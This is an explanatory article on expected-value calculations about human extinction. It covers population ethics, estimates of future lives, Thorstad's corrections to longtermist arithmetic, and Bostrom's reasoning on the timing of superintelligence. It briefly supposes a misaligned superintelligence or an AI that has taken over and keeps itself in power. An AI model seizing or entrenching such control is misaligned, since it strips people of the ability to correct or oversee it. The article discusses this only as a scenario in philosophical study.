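# Utilitarian calculation of existential outcomes and the limits of putting numbers on hypothetical futures

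## What does an expected-value calculation about humanity's survival consist of?

Some philosophers and economists treat the survival of humanity as a problem in expected value. They list the ways the future could go, give each a probability and a value, multiply the two and add up the products. They use the total to judge how much risk of human extinction is worth running, or worth paying to avoid. The reasoning fits best with utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. It developed in academic philosophy and entered public debate about artificial intelligence during the 2020s. It has many critics, largely because it concerns outcomes that have never happened.

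Suppose a government can spend $10 billion on a programme, such as shelters or monitoring for new pathogens, that lowers the chance of human extinction in the next ten years by one in a hundred million. If the chance was 1% before, it is 0.999999% afterwards. Hardly anyone has an intuition about whether such a small reduction is worth the money, which is much of the appeal of calculating.

The rule for calculating comes from decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, where the weights are the probabilities of those outcomes given the act. With "value" in place of "utility", the formula is

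EV(A) = Σ P(o | A) × V(o)

To calculate the expected value of an act A, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome o, V(o), by its probability if one performs A, P(o | A), and adds up the results. One should then choose the act with the highest expected value.

For the government's programme, let survival be worth S and extinction E. Let p be the chance of extinction without the programme, d the amount by which the programme lowers it, and c the value of whatever else the money could have bought. Then:

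EV(without the programme) = (1 − p)S + pE

EV(with the programme) = (1 − p + d)S + (p − d)E − c

Gain from the programme = d(S − E) − c

The original risk p has dropped out of the calculation. Someone who thinks extinction 1% likely and someone who thinks it 50% likely should agree about the programme if they agree on d. So a high estimate of the overall danger is not by itself a reason for any particular act. The original risk does matter if the programme removes a fixed share of it. Halving the risk, for example, does fifty times as much good when the risk is 50% as when it is 1%.

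### Four inputs

The calculation needs a list of possible outcomes, a probability for each, a value for each, and an estimate of how much the act changes the probabilities. All four are harder to determine than they appear in the example.

The calculation includes only two outcomes, survival and extinction, as if every future in which humanity survives were equally good. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that focusing only on existential risk would make sense if likely futures divided sharply into two kinds by their value, but that many actions can shape the long-term future without changing the risk of catastrophe. If this is right, the calculation needs to include surviving futures that differ in value.

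The values in an expected-value calculation have to measure how much better one outcome is than another, not just rank them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an umbrella. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.6, and a walker values being dry but encumbered at 5, being wet at 0, and being dry and unencumbered at 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5, and leaving it at home has an expected value of 4. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected value, 4.4 to 4. Agreeing that extinction is the worst outcome is therefore not enough for the calculation, which also requires a value for how much worse it is than the others.

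In the example, the difference the act makes is assumed. No real government ever learns that a programme has cut the risk by one in a hundred million. Estimating such a figure means comparing the world's history with the programme to its history without it, and anyone will observe at most one of the two.

Objections to these calculations target different inputs. Some critics attack the probabilities, arguing that an unprecedented event has none or that nobody has shown any skill at forecasting one. Others dispute the values, disagreeing about whether merely possible people matter. Some question the list of outcomes because they doubt that we can even conceive of the ones that matter. Others question the difference an act is supposed to make because they doubt that anyone can tell whether it makes the far future better or worse. Still others accept all four inputs but reject the expected-value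 rule itself, arguing that a tiny chance of something enormous should not settle what we do.

### Whose lives count

Utilitarians agree on what to promote when the number of people is fixed, but they disagree when an act changes how many people will ever live, as extinction does. *Population Ethics*, a survey article in an online textbook of utilitarianism, describes the total view and its rivals. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being, so the value of a population is the number of people times their average well-being (N × Q). A hundred people at level 10 are exactly as good as two hundred at level 5, and a new happy life adds as much value as the same amount of well-being spread among people who already exist.

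The total view is the usual form of what this literature calls an impersonal view, on which possible future people count as much as existing ones, so preventing their existence is a loss. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed the contrary thought: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." This thought is the basis of person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Some versions include everyone who will exist whatever we do, but the simplest version, which matters most for calculations about extinction, counts only the interests of people who already exist.

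To compare the programme's $10 billion cost with lives, we need an exchange rate. The US government has one, the "value of a statistical life", which it uses to estimate how much its citizens would pay to reduce their risk of death. The philosopher William MacAskill puts it at around $10 million in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). If we apply that rate to the whole world, the programme's cost is equivalent to 1,000 lives.

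On the person-affecting view, extinction would end the lives of the roughly eight billion people now alive, so lowering its chance by one in a hundred million saves about 80 lives in expectation. That is too few, by a factor of twelve, for the programme to pass.

The impersonal view also counts everybody who would have lived later. Thornley's *Summary* of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, reports an expected future population of at least 10^14, or a hundred trillion. With the same assumptions about shelters, pathogens and probabilities, the same one-in-a-hundred-million reduction in risk now saves an expected million lives, a thousand times what the programme needs to succeed.

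The exchange rate also deserves some suspicion, because the result depends on the assumed alternative use of the money. If the government could instead save lives in poor countries for $5,000 each, its $10 billion would save two million people. The programme would then do worse than this alternative even on the impersonal view, leaving aside whatever those two million people would do for the future.

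Both views have implications that are hard to accept. The total view implies that for any world of flourishing people, there is a better world with a large enough population in which no life is more than barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Defenders of the total view answer that every rival theory has similarly unwelcome implications, and they can cite theorems proving that no theory of population satisfies every principle people find compelling. Person-affecting views face a different objection. If coming into existence can be neither better nor worse for a person, it is hard to explain why one should not create a life of unrelenting suffering.

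The split also matters for less artificial cases. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive. For someone who counts only the living, that is a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, which makes it a very important concern but not one that overrides all others.

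He then added the complication that some people alive now might survive until technology could extend their lives enormously. The technology at issue today is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Writers often call its arrival the "singularity", and post-singularity survival means that a person or the species is still alive after superintelligence has transformed the world. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) supposes that a person might then expect to live some 1,400 more years instead of 40.

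On the person-affecting view, the prospect of very long lives raises the value of preventing extinction and the value of saving the 1,000 people whom the money could have helped in other ways. Both rise in the same proportion, so the government's programme is still not justified on that view. Long lives change the verdict only on acts that alter the chance of getting them, such as speeding up or slowing down the development of AI. The two views also differ on these acts. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that when speed and safety conflict, a total utilitarian should always choose safety, whereas a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of a species-ending disaster against the risk that people die of old age while they wait.

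### Catastrophe and credence

Most of these calculations concern existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe. Permanence distinguishes it from what Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a catastrophic disaster, which affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery. Europe, for example, recovered from the Black Death, which killed a third of its population. Grey and Segerie list extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among the existential outcomes that might come from AI.

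Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorts existential catastrophes into four classes: humanity goes extinct early, stagnates permanently below technological maturity, reaches maturity in a dismally flawed way, or reaches maturity in a good state but later ruins itself. The first two are matters of fact, but whether a future is dismally flawed depends on what one values. Anyone who puts a probability on existential catastrophe as a whole has therefore already made some moral judgements in deciding what to count.

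The probabilities in these calculations are credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a number between 0 and 1. It differs from an observed frequency, such as the share of healthy people in their early twenties who die each year in rich countries. That share is between 0.05% and 0.08%, and it comes from counting people and deaths. Nobody can count extinctions of humanity in this way. Bostrom uses a slightly stricter standard, the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence now available. In his example, a cave that happens to be empty is still unsafe, in the sense that matters for a decision, for a traveller who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there.

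P(doom) is the probability a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Some people count only the death of every human being as doom, while others include a permanent loss of control. Some give a deadline, and some assume that superintelligence will exist. Two people who both say 10% may therefore be estimating the probability of different events.

### From Pascal to P(doom)

This kind of calculation is older than the worry about extinction. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should wager on God's existence because any positive probability of an infinite reward outweighs every finite stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking's description of the argument as "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory". Because Pascal's reward is infinite, an even chance of winning it has the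 same expected value as a one-in-a-trillion chance. Calculations about extinction generally use huge but finite values, so the size of the probability affects the answer.

Parfit brought the end of humanity into the matter in 1984. He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people, he believed, think that the greater difference lies between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars very much greater. With today's population, moving from peace to the first war costs about 7.9 billion lives, and moving from the first war to the second costs another 80 million. A person who counts only the living will therefore side with the majority. Parfit's reason for disagreeing was the future. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, civilisation is only a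 few thousand years old, and the second war destroys all that would have followed. (He takes it that the surviving 1% could rebuild.)

Bostrom's 2003 paper used this reasoning to argue that reducing existential risk should take priority over settling space quickly. Each year of delay forgoes an enormous number of happy lives, but it loses only a tiny part of a future that might last billions of years, whereas extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so he reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. His 2013 paper recommended a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Even on his most cautious estimate of the lives at stake, 10^16, he found that minute reductions in risk have a higher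 expected value than saving millions of people for certain. He also reported that people who had studied the question typically put the total risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent, and conceded that such figures rest heavily on subjective judgement.

The term P(doom) began as shorthand among AI researchers and in the rationalist community, an online movement devoted to better reasoning. It spread to newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. By then, prominent people in the field were giving estimates from under 0.01% to over 95%. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. CBS News (2026) reported the remark and a colleague's resignation over similar concerns in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

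The economist Tim Harford found the term "suddenly mainstream". In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who called a figure of 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (first published in 2024, reposted in October 2026) goes further, arguing that policymakers should recognise that these numbers, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast they meet, do not come from a validated model or method.

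## Do calculations that count all future people survive correction?

On the impersonal view, the case for reducing extinction risk depends above all on how many people are still to come. Published estimates range from about twenty billion to 10^52. The gap comes from different assumptions about how long humanity will last and how far it will spread, and has little to do with moral philosophy.

### The standard case

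Bostrom's 2013 paper contains the simplest version of the calculation. Suppose humanity never leaves Earth, its population stays at one billion, and it survives for the billion years or so that the planet remains habitable. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10^-8), a change nobody could detect, would then save an expected 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, or a hundred million. Bostrom called these assumptions conservative because they leave out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including both raises his total number of future lives from 10^16 to 10^52.

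In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate the number of future lives in a range of scenarios. For each region humanity might occupy, they multiply the number of lives it could support per century by the number of centuries civilisation might last there.

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
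| Earth, with digital minds | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

The largest scenario one takes at all seriously determines the expected number of future lives. A 0.01% credence in biological humans filling the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives to that number, and how one divides the remaining 99.99% among other scenarios hardly changes it. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 as their main estimate. They also run their calculations with 10^18 and 10^14, so that readers who doubt the more speculative scenarios can see the results without them.

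Their example with the best data is asteroid detection. By 2012 NASA had spent $71 million on the Spaceguard Survey, a search for large asteroids on course for the Earth. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the impact of an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide would have a 1% chance of ending humanity, and that advance warning would cut this chance by a twentieth. Each $100 then lowered the risk of extinction by about 5 × 10^-16. If 10^18 people are still to come, the survey saved lives at 20 cents each. If only 10^14 are, the price was $2,000, which is still half the $4,000 or so that it costs to save a life from malaria with bednets. (The paper's critic David Thorstad quotes their estimate as fourteen cents per life, which is close to the 20 cents that the 2021 figures give. A version of the paper has since appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a volume that Greaves edited with Jacob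 Barrett and Thorstad himself.)

The survey did the easier part of the search. Finding the remaining large asteroids might cost another $1.2 billion, and the chance that one of them hits the Earth in the next hundred years is about one in 150 million. Assuming 10^14 future lives, the search would cost over $3 million per life saved. It would be as cost-effective as bednets only if the expected number of future people were nearly 10^17.

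In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad makes his own estimate for the survey and reaches a similar verdict. He considers smaller asteroids, over a kilometre wide, which strike about once in 6,000 centuries, and assumes that an undetected strike has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. With only 10^13 future lives, he reports a cost of about $7 per life, but his inputs give about $42,000. The $7 figure requires leaving out the one-in-6,000 chance of a strike. With 10^18 future lives, the same inputs give 42 cents. The survey could therefore be a worse buy than bednets or one of the best purchases any government has ever made, depending on the number of future lives, which astronomers cannot supply.

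### Ten million centuries

Thorstad, in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023; published in *Ethics* in 2024), argues that calculations like these inflate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude. He grants the total view and the expected-value rule, and disputes only the numbers.

He begins with the difference between period risk and cumulative risk. Period risk is the chance of catastrophe in one period, such as a century, and cumulative risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe over many periods. If the risk is r in every century, the cumulative risk over N centuries is

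1 − (1 − r)^N

and the chance of surviving them all is (1 − r)^N. Bostrom's 10^16 people exist only if humanity survives ten million centuries. For the chance of that to reach even 10^-8, the risk must be no more than about two in a million per century. (Thorstad's working paper prints 1.6 × 10^-6, but the formula gives 1.8 × 10^-6.)

People who worry about extinction think the present risk is far higher. The philosopher Toby Ord puts existential risk by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median of 19% for extinction. If the risk stays at 20% per century, the chance of lasting ten million centuries is less than 10^-969,000. Halving this century's risk multiplies that chance by only nine-eighths. A cut of 10^-8 in cumulative risk would therefore be an enormous achievement. It would require the risk to be about a hundred thousand times lower than these estimates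 in every century, including those whose inhabitants we cannot influence.

We may be able to lower the risk in our own century. To value that, Thorstad's companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, uses a simple model due to Ord. Let every century of human life have the same value v and every century carry the same risk r. Averting a catastrophe now then gains, on average, 1/r centuries, counting the present one. That is five centuries if r is 20%, and a thousand if r is 0.1%. Lowering this century's risk by an amount d is therefore worth

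d × v / r

If we remove a fraction f of the present risk, d equals f × r, the two r's cancel, and the gain is f × v. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

This affects whether the government programme that lowers extinction risk by one in a hundred million is worth its cost, which is equivalent to 1,000 lives. With 10^14 future lives, the programme saves an expected million. With ten billion lives per century and a continuing extinction risk of 20% per century, it saves only 500 and is not worth the cost, even though all future people count. At a continuing risk of 1%, it saves 10,000 and is worth the cost. High risk in later centuries lowers the value of surviving this one, so people who call the future very dangerous to justify spending on preventing extinction may be undermining their own case.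 A continuing risk of 20% also reduces the delay that Bostrom thought worth accepting for a one-percentage-point cut in risk from ten million years to five years, which is 1% of the expected five centuries.

Thorstad also allows for later centuries being better or more populous than ours. Suppose that the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from the present, so that the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times v. This growth adds far more to the value of reducing risk if the risk is already low. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 4.5 centuries like ours if the risk is 20% per century, but around five million if it is 0.02%.

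### The price of biosecurity

The second correction concerns background risk, the risk from everything that a given programme does not address. Thorstad's example is Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017). *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* supposes that spending $250 billion to strengthen the world's defences against disease would lower the risk of extinction from a biological catastrophe by 1% of its existing level. It assumes a population of ten billion for another million years, which puts 10^16 years of life at stake.

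They estimate the biological risk in three ways and call the results initial guesses. The first estimate is the median answer in the 2008 Oxford survey, which was 2% by 2100 for an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for a natural one. The second multiplies the chance that research on dangerous pathogens sets off a pandemic by a one-in-10,000 chance that such a pandemic ends humanity, a figure they admit is somewhat arbitrary. For the third, they fit a curve to the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks and extend it to events that kill more than five billion people.

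If the biological risk is 2% per century, the programme lowers it by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. That reduction is worth 2 × 10^12 years of life, at a cost of $0.125 each. Governments commonly pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, and the best global health charities pay about $100.

A risk of 2% per century, however, is inconsistent with a future of a million years. Even if disease were the only threat, humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 centuries at that rate would be below one in 10^87. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk and the length of the future separately, although a higher risk makes a long future less likely.

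Thorstad recalculates with a total risk of 20% per century from all causes. At that level of risk, preventing a biological catastrophe now gains five centuries on average, because a different catastrophe is likely before long. If the programme also cuts biological risk by 1% in every later century, the multiplier rises from 5 to 25, compared with the 10,000 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie in effect used. The price of a year of life then rises from $0.125 to about $50, a factor of 400. If the programme affects only our own century, which seems more realistic for money spent today, the price is $250.

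| Source of the risk estimate | Biological risk per century | Original cost per life-year | Total risk 20%, cut in every century | Total risk 20%, cut in this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $2,000 | $250 to $10,000 |
| Pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $62,500 to $3.1 million |
| Past wars and attacks | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 |

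(The upper costs in the survey row are higher than Thorstad's, because he copied the survey's lower risk figure as 0.5% instead of 0.05%.)

After both corrections, no cost in the table is lower than the charities' $100. Some are still low enough for a government that pays tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, so the programme may be sensible public spending. But the corrected figures no longer support the claim that it is hundreds of times better than any other use of the money.

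Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI survive the same corrections better. They suppose that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of such cases. The spending would therefore lower the risk by one in 100,000 in absolute terms, far more per dollar than asteroid detection. Even if the background risk is 20% per century and the spending lowers only this century's risk, it saves about 500,000 lives at $2,000 each, half the cost per life of bednets. This case works without an enormous future, but it depends on the claim that $1 billion prevents 1% of catastrophes, for which Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence. If the true share is a hundredth of that, saving a life costs $200,000.

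### How many people will there be?

Some estimates of future population are based on carrying capacity, the number of people a place could hold. Thorstad's third correction is to instead use demographers' projections of how many children people will have.

Demographic projections suggest far fewer future people than MacAskill's estimate of 5 × 10^16 for an Earthbound future. Women had over five children each in 1965 and now have about 2.3. In most rich countries, the figure has been below two, roughly the level that keeps a population steady, for decades. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by about 2100, at no more than 11 or 12 billion, and then fall. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman and stays there. Only twenty to thirty billion more people would then ever be born, even if no catastrophe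 occurs. Raising fertility to 1.8 still gives only about thirty billion.

With thirty billion people to come, the government's programme saves about 300 future lives, again too few. Other policies also rank higher. Thorstad points out that raising the birth rate might matter more than preventing extinction if the future population would otherwise be small. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2025) argues that it is not, under standard population models. Thorstad reports their argument that a war or famine in the coming decades could reduce the number of future lives by between a hundredth and a tenth as much as extinction would.

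Fertility might not stay below replacement for two thousand years. Groups that have many children could become a growing share of the population, or technology could make child-rearing much easier. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in the most fertile groups too, and that children only partly inherit their parents' wish for large families. Washing machines and shorter working hours made child-rearing easier but have not reversed the decline. These are good reasons to expect a smaller population over the next few centuries, but they are weaker support for any claim about the year 4000, and Thorstad asks readers to stay uncertain about forecasts that long. His correction also covers only biological humans. A population of digital minds designed to value expansion might well grow until it filled the available space.

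### How quickly does influence fade?

Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, builds a model to test the objection that we cannot predictably influence such distant futures, however large they might be. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. A health programme brings a certain gain of 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by about two in a hundred trillion, a number calculated from his other figures.

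Tarsney supposes that after that thousand years, humanity begins to settle the stars in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The Earth yields 6 billion years of healthy life per year, and each settled star yields another 300 million. He also assumes a constant annual chance, r, that something wipes out the difference the money made, such as a later extinction. The chance that the difference still exists after t years is e^(−rt), which shrinks exponentially, while the number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of time.

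The survival programme has a higher expected value than the health programme if r is below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% per century. At that rate, our influence has a half-life of about 5,100 years. At the 20% per century that pessimists suggest, the half-life is about 310 years, and the health programme has a much higher expected value.

Thorstad reruns the model with slower settlers, assuming that colonists take a thousand years to fill a planet before anyone wants to leave and that the next star is five light-years away. The risk then has to be below about 0.15% per century, which corresponds to a half-life of about 48,000 years. If humanity stays on Earth, Tarsney's figures imply a limit of roughly one in a million per century, and a half-life of nearly 60 million years.

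These thresholds are stricter than they need to be. According to Thornley's summary of the paper, Tarsney deliberately chose assumptions that count against longtermism, including a low estimate of how far spending can reduce the risk of extinction. Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI spending implies an effect per dollar half a million times as large. If that guess is accepted, the calculation can favour the far future even with much higher risk in later centuries. But for most programmes with published estimates, it does so only if risk falls far below its supposed present level and stays there.

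### The time of perils

Many people who think extinction is likely this century also believe that, if humanity survives, the risk will fall to a very low level for good. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan, for example, held that humanity is passing through a time of perils, in which it has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. This view is the strongest reply to Thorstad because it accepts his formulas and denies only that the risk, r, is constant.

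In *High risk, low reward* he works out what the reply requires. Suppose that the perils last N centuries at risk r, and that the future after them is worth V_safe. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

f v [1 − (1 − r)^N] + r (1 − r)^(N−1) f V_safe

The term before the plus sign never exceeds the value of one century. The rest of the value depends on the chance of reaching safety and on how long safety lasts. Suppose the present risk is 20% and a programme removes a tenth of it. If the perils last two centuries, the programme is worth 16 centuries of human life when the later risk is 0.1% per century, and 160 when it is 0.01%. With the later risk at 0.1%, the programme's value falls to 2.8 centuries if the perils last ten centuries, and to a tenth of a century if they last fifty, the same as with no safe period at all.

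So the period of danger must be short and the safety that follows nearly perfect. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend almost everything on surviving. The second is practically certain to die, and would do better to spend the money on enjoying the time that remains.

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wise enough for the risk to fall this far. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail, and tries to estimate what particular improvements could achieve. If all countries merged into one state that cared about everyone, a government that now looks after 5% of the world's people would have twenty times as many to protect, and so at most twenty times the reason to prevent extinction. For China and India, which each have over 15% of the world's people, the factor would be less than seven. Even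 a twentyfold reduction would only lower a risk of 20% per century to 1%, which is still far too high.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a stronger argument from economics in 2020. As people grow richer, additional consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a rational society would spend more and more on safety. He proved that under certain conditions the risk then falls exponentially towards zero. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists worry about new technology. Technology also contributes to safety, and the same invention can do both, as with equipment that could push an asteroid either away from the Earth or towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that society spends the ideal amount on safety, but each country receives only a fraction of the benefit of preventing extinction and would like the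 others to pay, so it will probably spend too little. The ideal is also very demanding over long periods, because if one generation runs a 10% risk, a hundred thousand later generations have to run no risk at all to bring the average back to one in a million.

Thorstad concludes that nobody has given good enough reasons to believe in a time of perils of the required kind, though these arguments don't show that one is impossible. He sets aside the suggestion that advanced AI might end the perils by managing every other danger, because he thinks it raises too many questions to settle in a single paper. Many people now believe in a time of perils mainly because of this suggestion.

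### What could justify one per cent?

Defenders of the standard case can also reply that they do not have to believe in lasting safety. It is enough not to rule it out. Suppose that somebody has 99% credence in a risk of 20% per century and 1% credence in a risk of one in a million. The average of the two risks is about 20%, which suggests a future of five centuries. But the expected length of the future is the average of the two lengths:

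0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,000 centuries

Nearly all of this comes from the 1%. At ten billion lives per century, it amounts to 10^14 lives, the same total that the corrections seemed to have eliminated.

The result depends on what the 1% refers to. If it is the chance that extinction risk is tiny now and always will be, a safety programme has almost nothing to remove. Removing a tenth of a constant risk r is worth a tenth of a century whatever r is, so averaging over different values of r changes nothing. The total becomes large again if the programme lowers the risk by the same absolute amount whether or not the risk is tiny, or if the 1% is a credence in a time of perils. For example, given a 1% chance that risk will drop from 20% to one in a million after this century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.02 × 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 200 centuries.

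The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, makes this reply with larger numbers. He supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that humanity, having escaped one catastrophe, reaches that point without another. Together these make reducing risk a hundred times less valuable. A 1% chance that future people will fill the space available to them divides the value by another hundred. Adelstein gives Bostrom's figure of 10^52 lives a 0.01% chance of being right, which still leaves 10^48. Reducing risk by one part in 10^20 then saves 10^28 lives, a number that would remain enormous after corrections of a few orders of magnitude.

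His arithmetic is sound, and it shows how confident a sceptic would have to be. Without the possibility of lasting safety, one would expect humanity to survive for five centuries. For that possibility to add less than another five, one's credence that the risk is one in a million per century would have to be below five in a million. It is hard to see what evidence about the next million centuries could support such certainty. Greaves and MacAskill make a related point about space settlement when they ask readers whether learning that our descendants had spread across many solar systems would surprise them as much as winning the lottery.

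However, a credence of 1% is not justified just because five in a million looks overconfident. Greaves and MacAskill cite benchmarks that help show how low the risk would have to fall. Judging by natural causes of extinction alone, humanity can expect to last at least 87,000 years, which corresponds to a risk of roughly 0.1% per century. Mass extinctions occur every 30 to 100 million years, or about one to three times in a million centuries. To bring the total risk down to one in a million per century, our descendants would have to eliminate practically every danger of their own making and also survive most mass extinctions.

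Two mechanisms might make civilisation lastingly safe. The first is spreading out. A reader of Adelstein's post remarks that a civilisation spread over several star systems and able to keep spreading would be very hard to destroy completely. This is plausible for asteroids and pandemics, but less so for a hostile AI that could also travel between stars. The second is a superintelligence that controls civilisation and prevents disasters. Greaves and MacAskill describe how such a system could watch everything, copy itself and last as long as civilisation does, but they present it as a danger because it could equally keep a dictator, or an AI that had taken over, in power. Since a lasting future could also be permanently bad, a credence in lasting safety can't be treated as a credence in a large amount of value.

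I think these considerations are enough to reject a credence of one in a billion, but far too weak to distinguish 1% from 0.01%. That difference matters because the expected future is 10,000 centuries at 1% and about 100 at 0.01%. The result is just as sensitive to omitted possibilities. Adding a one-in-a-thousand credence that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, ten million centuries from now, doubles the higher figure.

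In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad also argues that for most acts, the probability of a lasting effect falls faster than the size of the effect grows. If the effects of an act followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of its saving more than fifty would be below one in a million, and the chance of its saving 10^20 would add a negligible amount to its expected value. Adelstein replies that we cannot be certain of any such distribution, and that even the slightest credence in one that makes huge effects more likely would let them dominate the calculation again.

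That is true of every act. Bednets might also affect the far future, and Greaves and MacAskill explicitly leave those effects out of the comparison. Another reader of Adelstein's post applies the point to the infinite values that he thinks possible, arguing that if one option has infinite expected value because of some remote possibility, so does every other option that leaves the possibility open. To favour a particular programme, one has to show that it makes a good long future more likely than the alternatives do, which does not follow from the size of that future.

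Tarsney finds the case for longtermism robust for anyone who simply maximises expected value and accepts minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. But he also finds that, on some reasonable views about the world, almost all of longtermism's advantage comes from those minuscule probabilities. A better estimate of r cannot settle whether they should decide the matter, because that dispute is about the expected-value rule.

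## How much risk should people alive today accept for a chance of very long lives?

On the impersonal view, the people now alive hardly affect the calculation, because they are so few compared with those who might come later. Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that if only people now alive count, superintelligence could be worth a very large risk, because life without it is not safe either. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century. Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it.

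### Now or never

The simplest version of the calculation allows only two choices: launch superintelligence immediately or never. Bostrom's figure of 40 more years without it is roughly world life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus the median age, a little over 30. His 1,400 years with it assume that medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the 0.0007 or so of a healthy 20-year-old, since 1/0.0007 is about 1,400. If a launch kills everyone with probability x and otherwise gives everyone these long lives, it raises life expectancy when

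(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds if x is below about 97%.

More generally, let m0 be the yearly death rate before a launch and m1 the rate after a successful one, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises from 97.1% to 98.6%. If superintelligence instead leaves ageing untreated and raises life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or one third.

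These limits are break-even points. Even with a 96% chance that everyone dies immediately, launching raises life expectancy from 40 years to 56.

The calculation also has only two outcomes, long life and death. Bostrom notes that some people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with ours, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher than 97%. A commenter on the paper suggested that a failed launch might instead leave large numbers of people in inescapable servitude. If every failure condemned people to 1,400 years as bad as the successful outcome is good, the tolerable chance would fall to 49%. If only one failure in ten did, it would be 88%.

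### How long to wait

Delay gives researchers time to make a launch safer, but people die while they wait. Suppose that the risk of a launch falls at a constant relative rate k, from p0 today to p0 × e^(−kt) after t years. Appendix A of Bostrom's paper gives the life expectancy of people now alive if the launch happens at time t:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−kt)) / m1

The first term is the number of years people can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that would follow.

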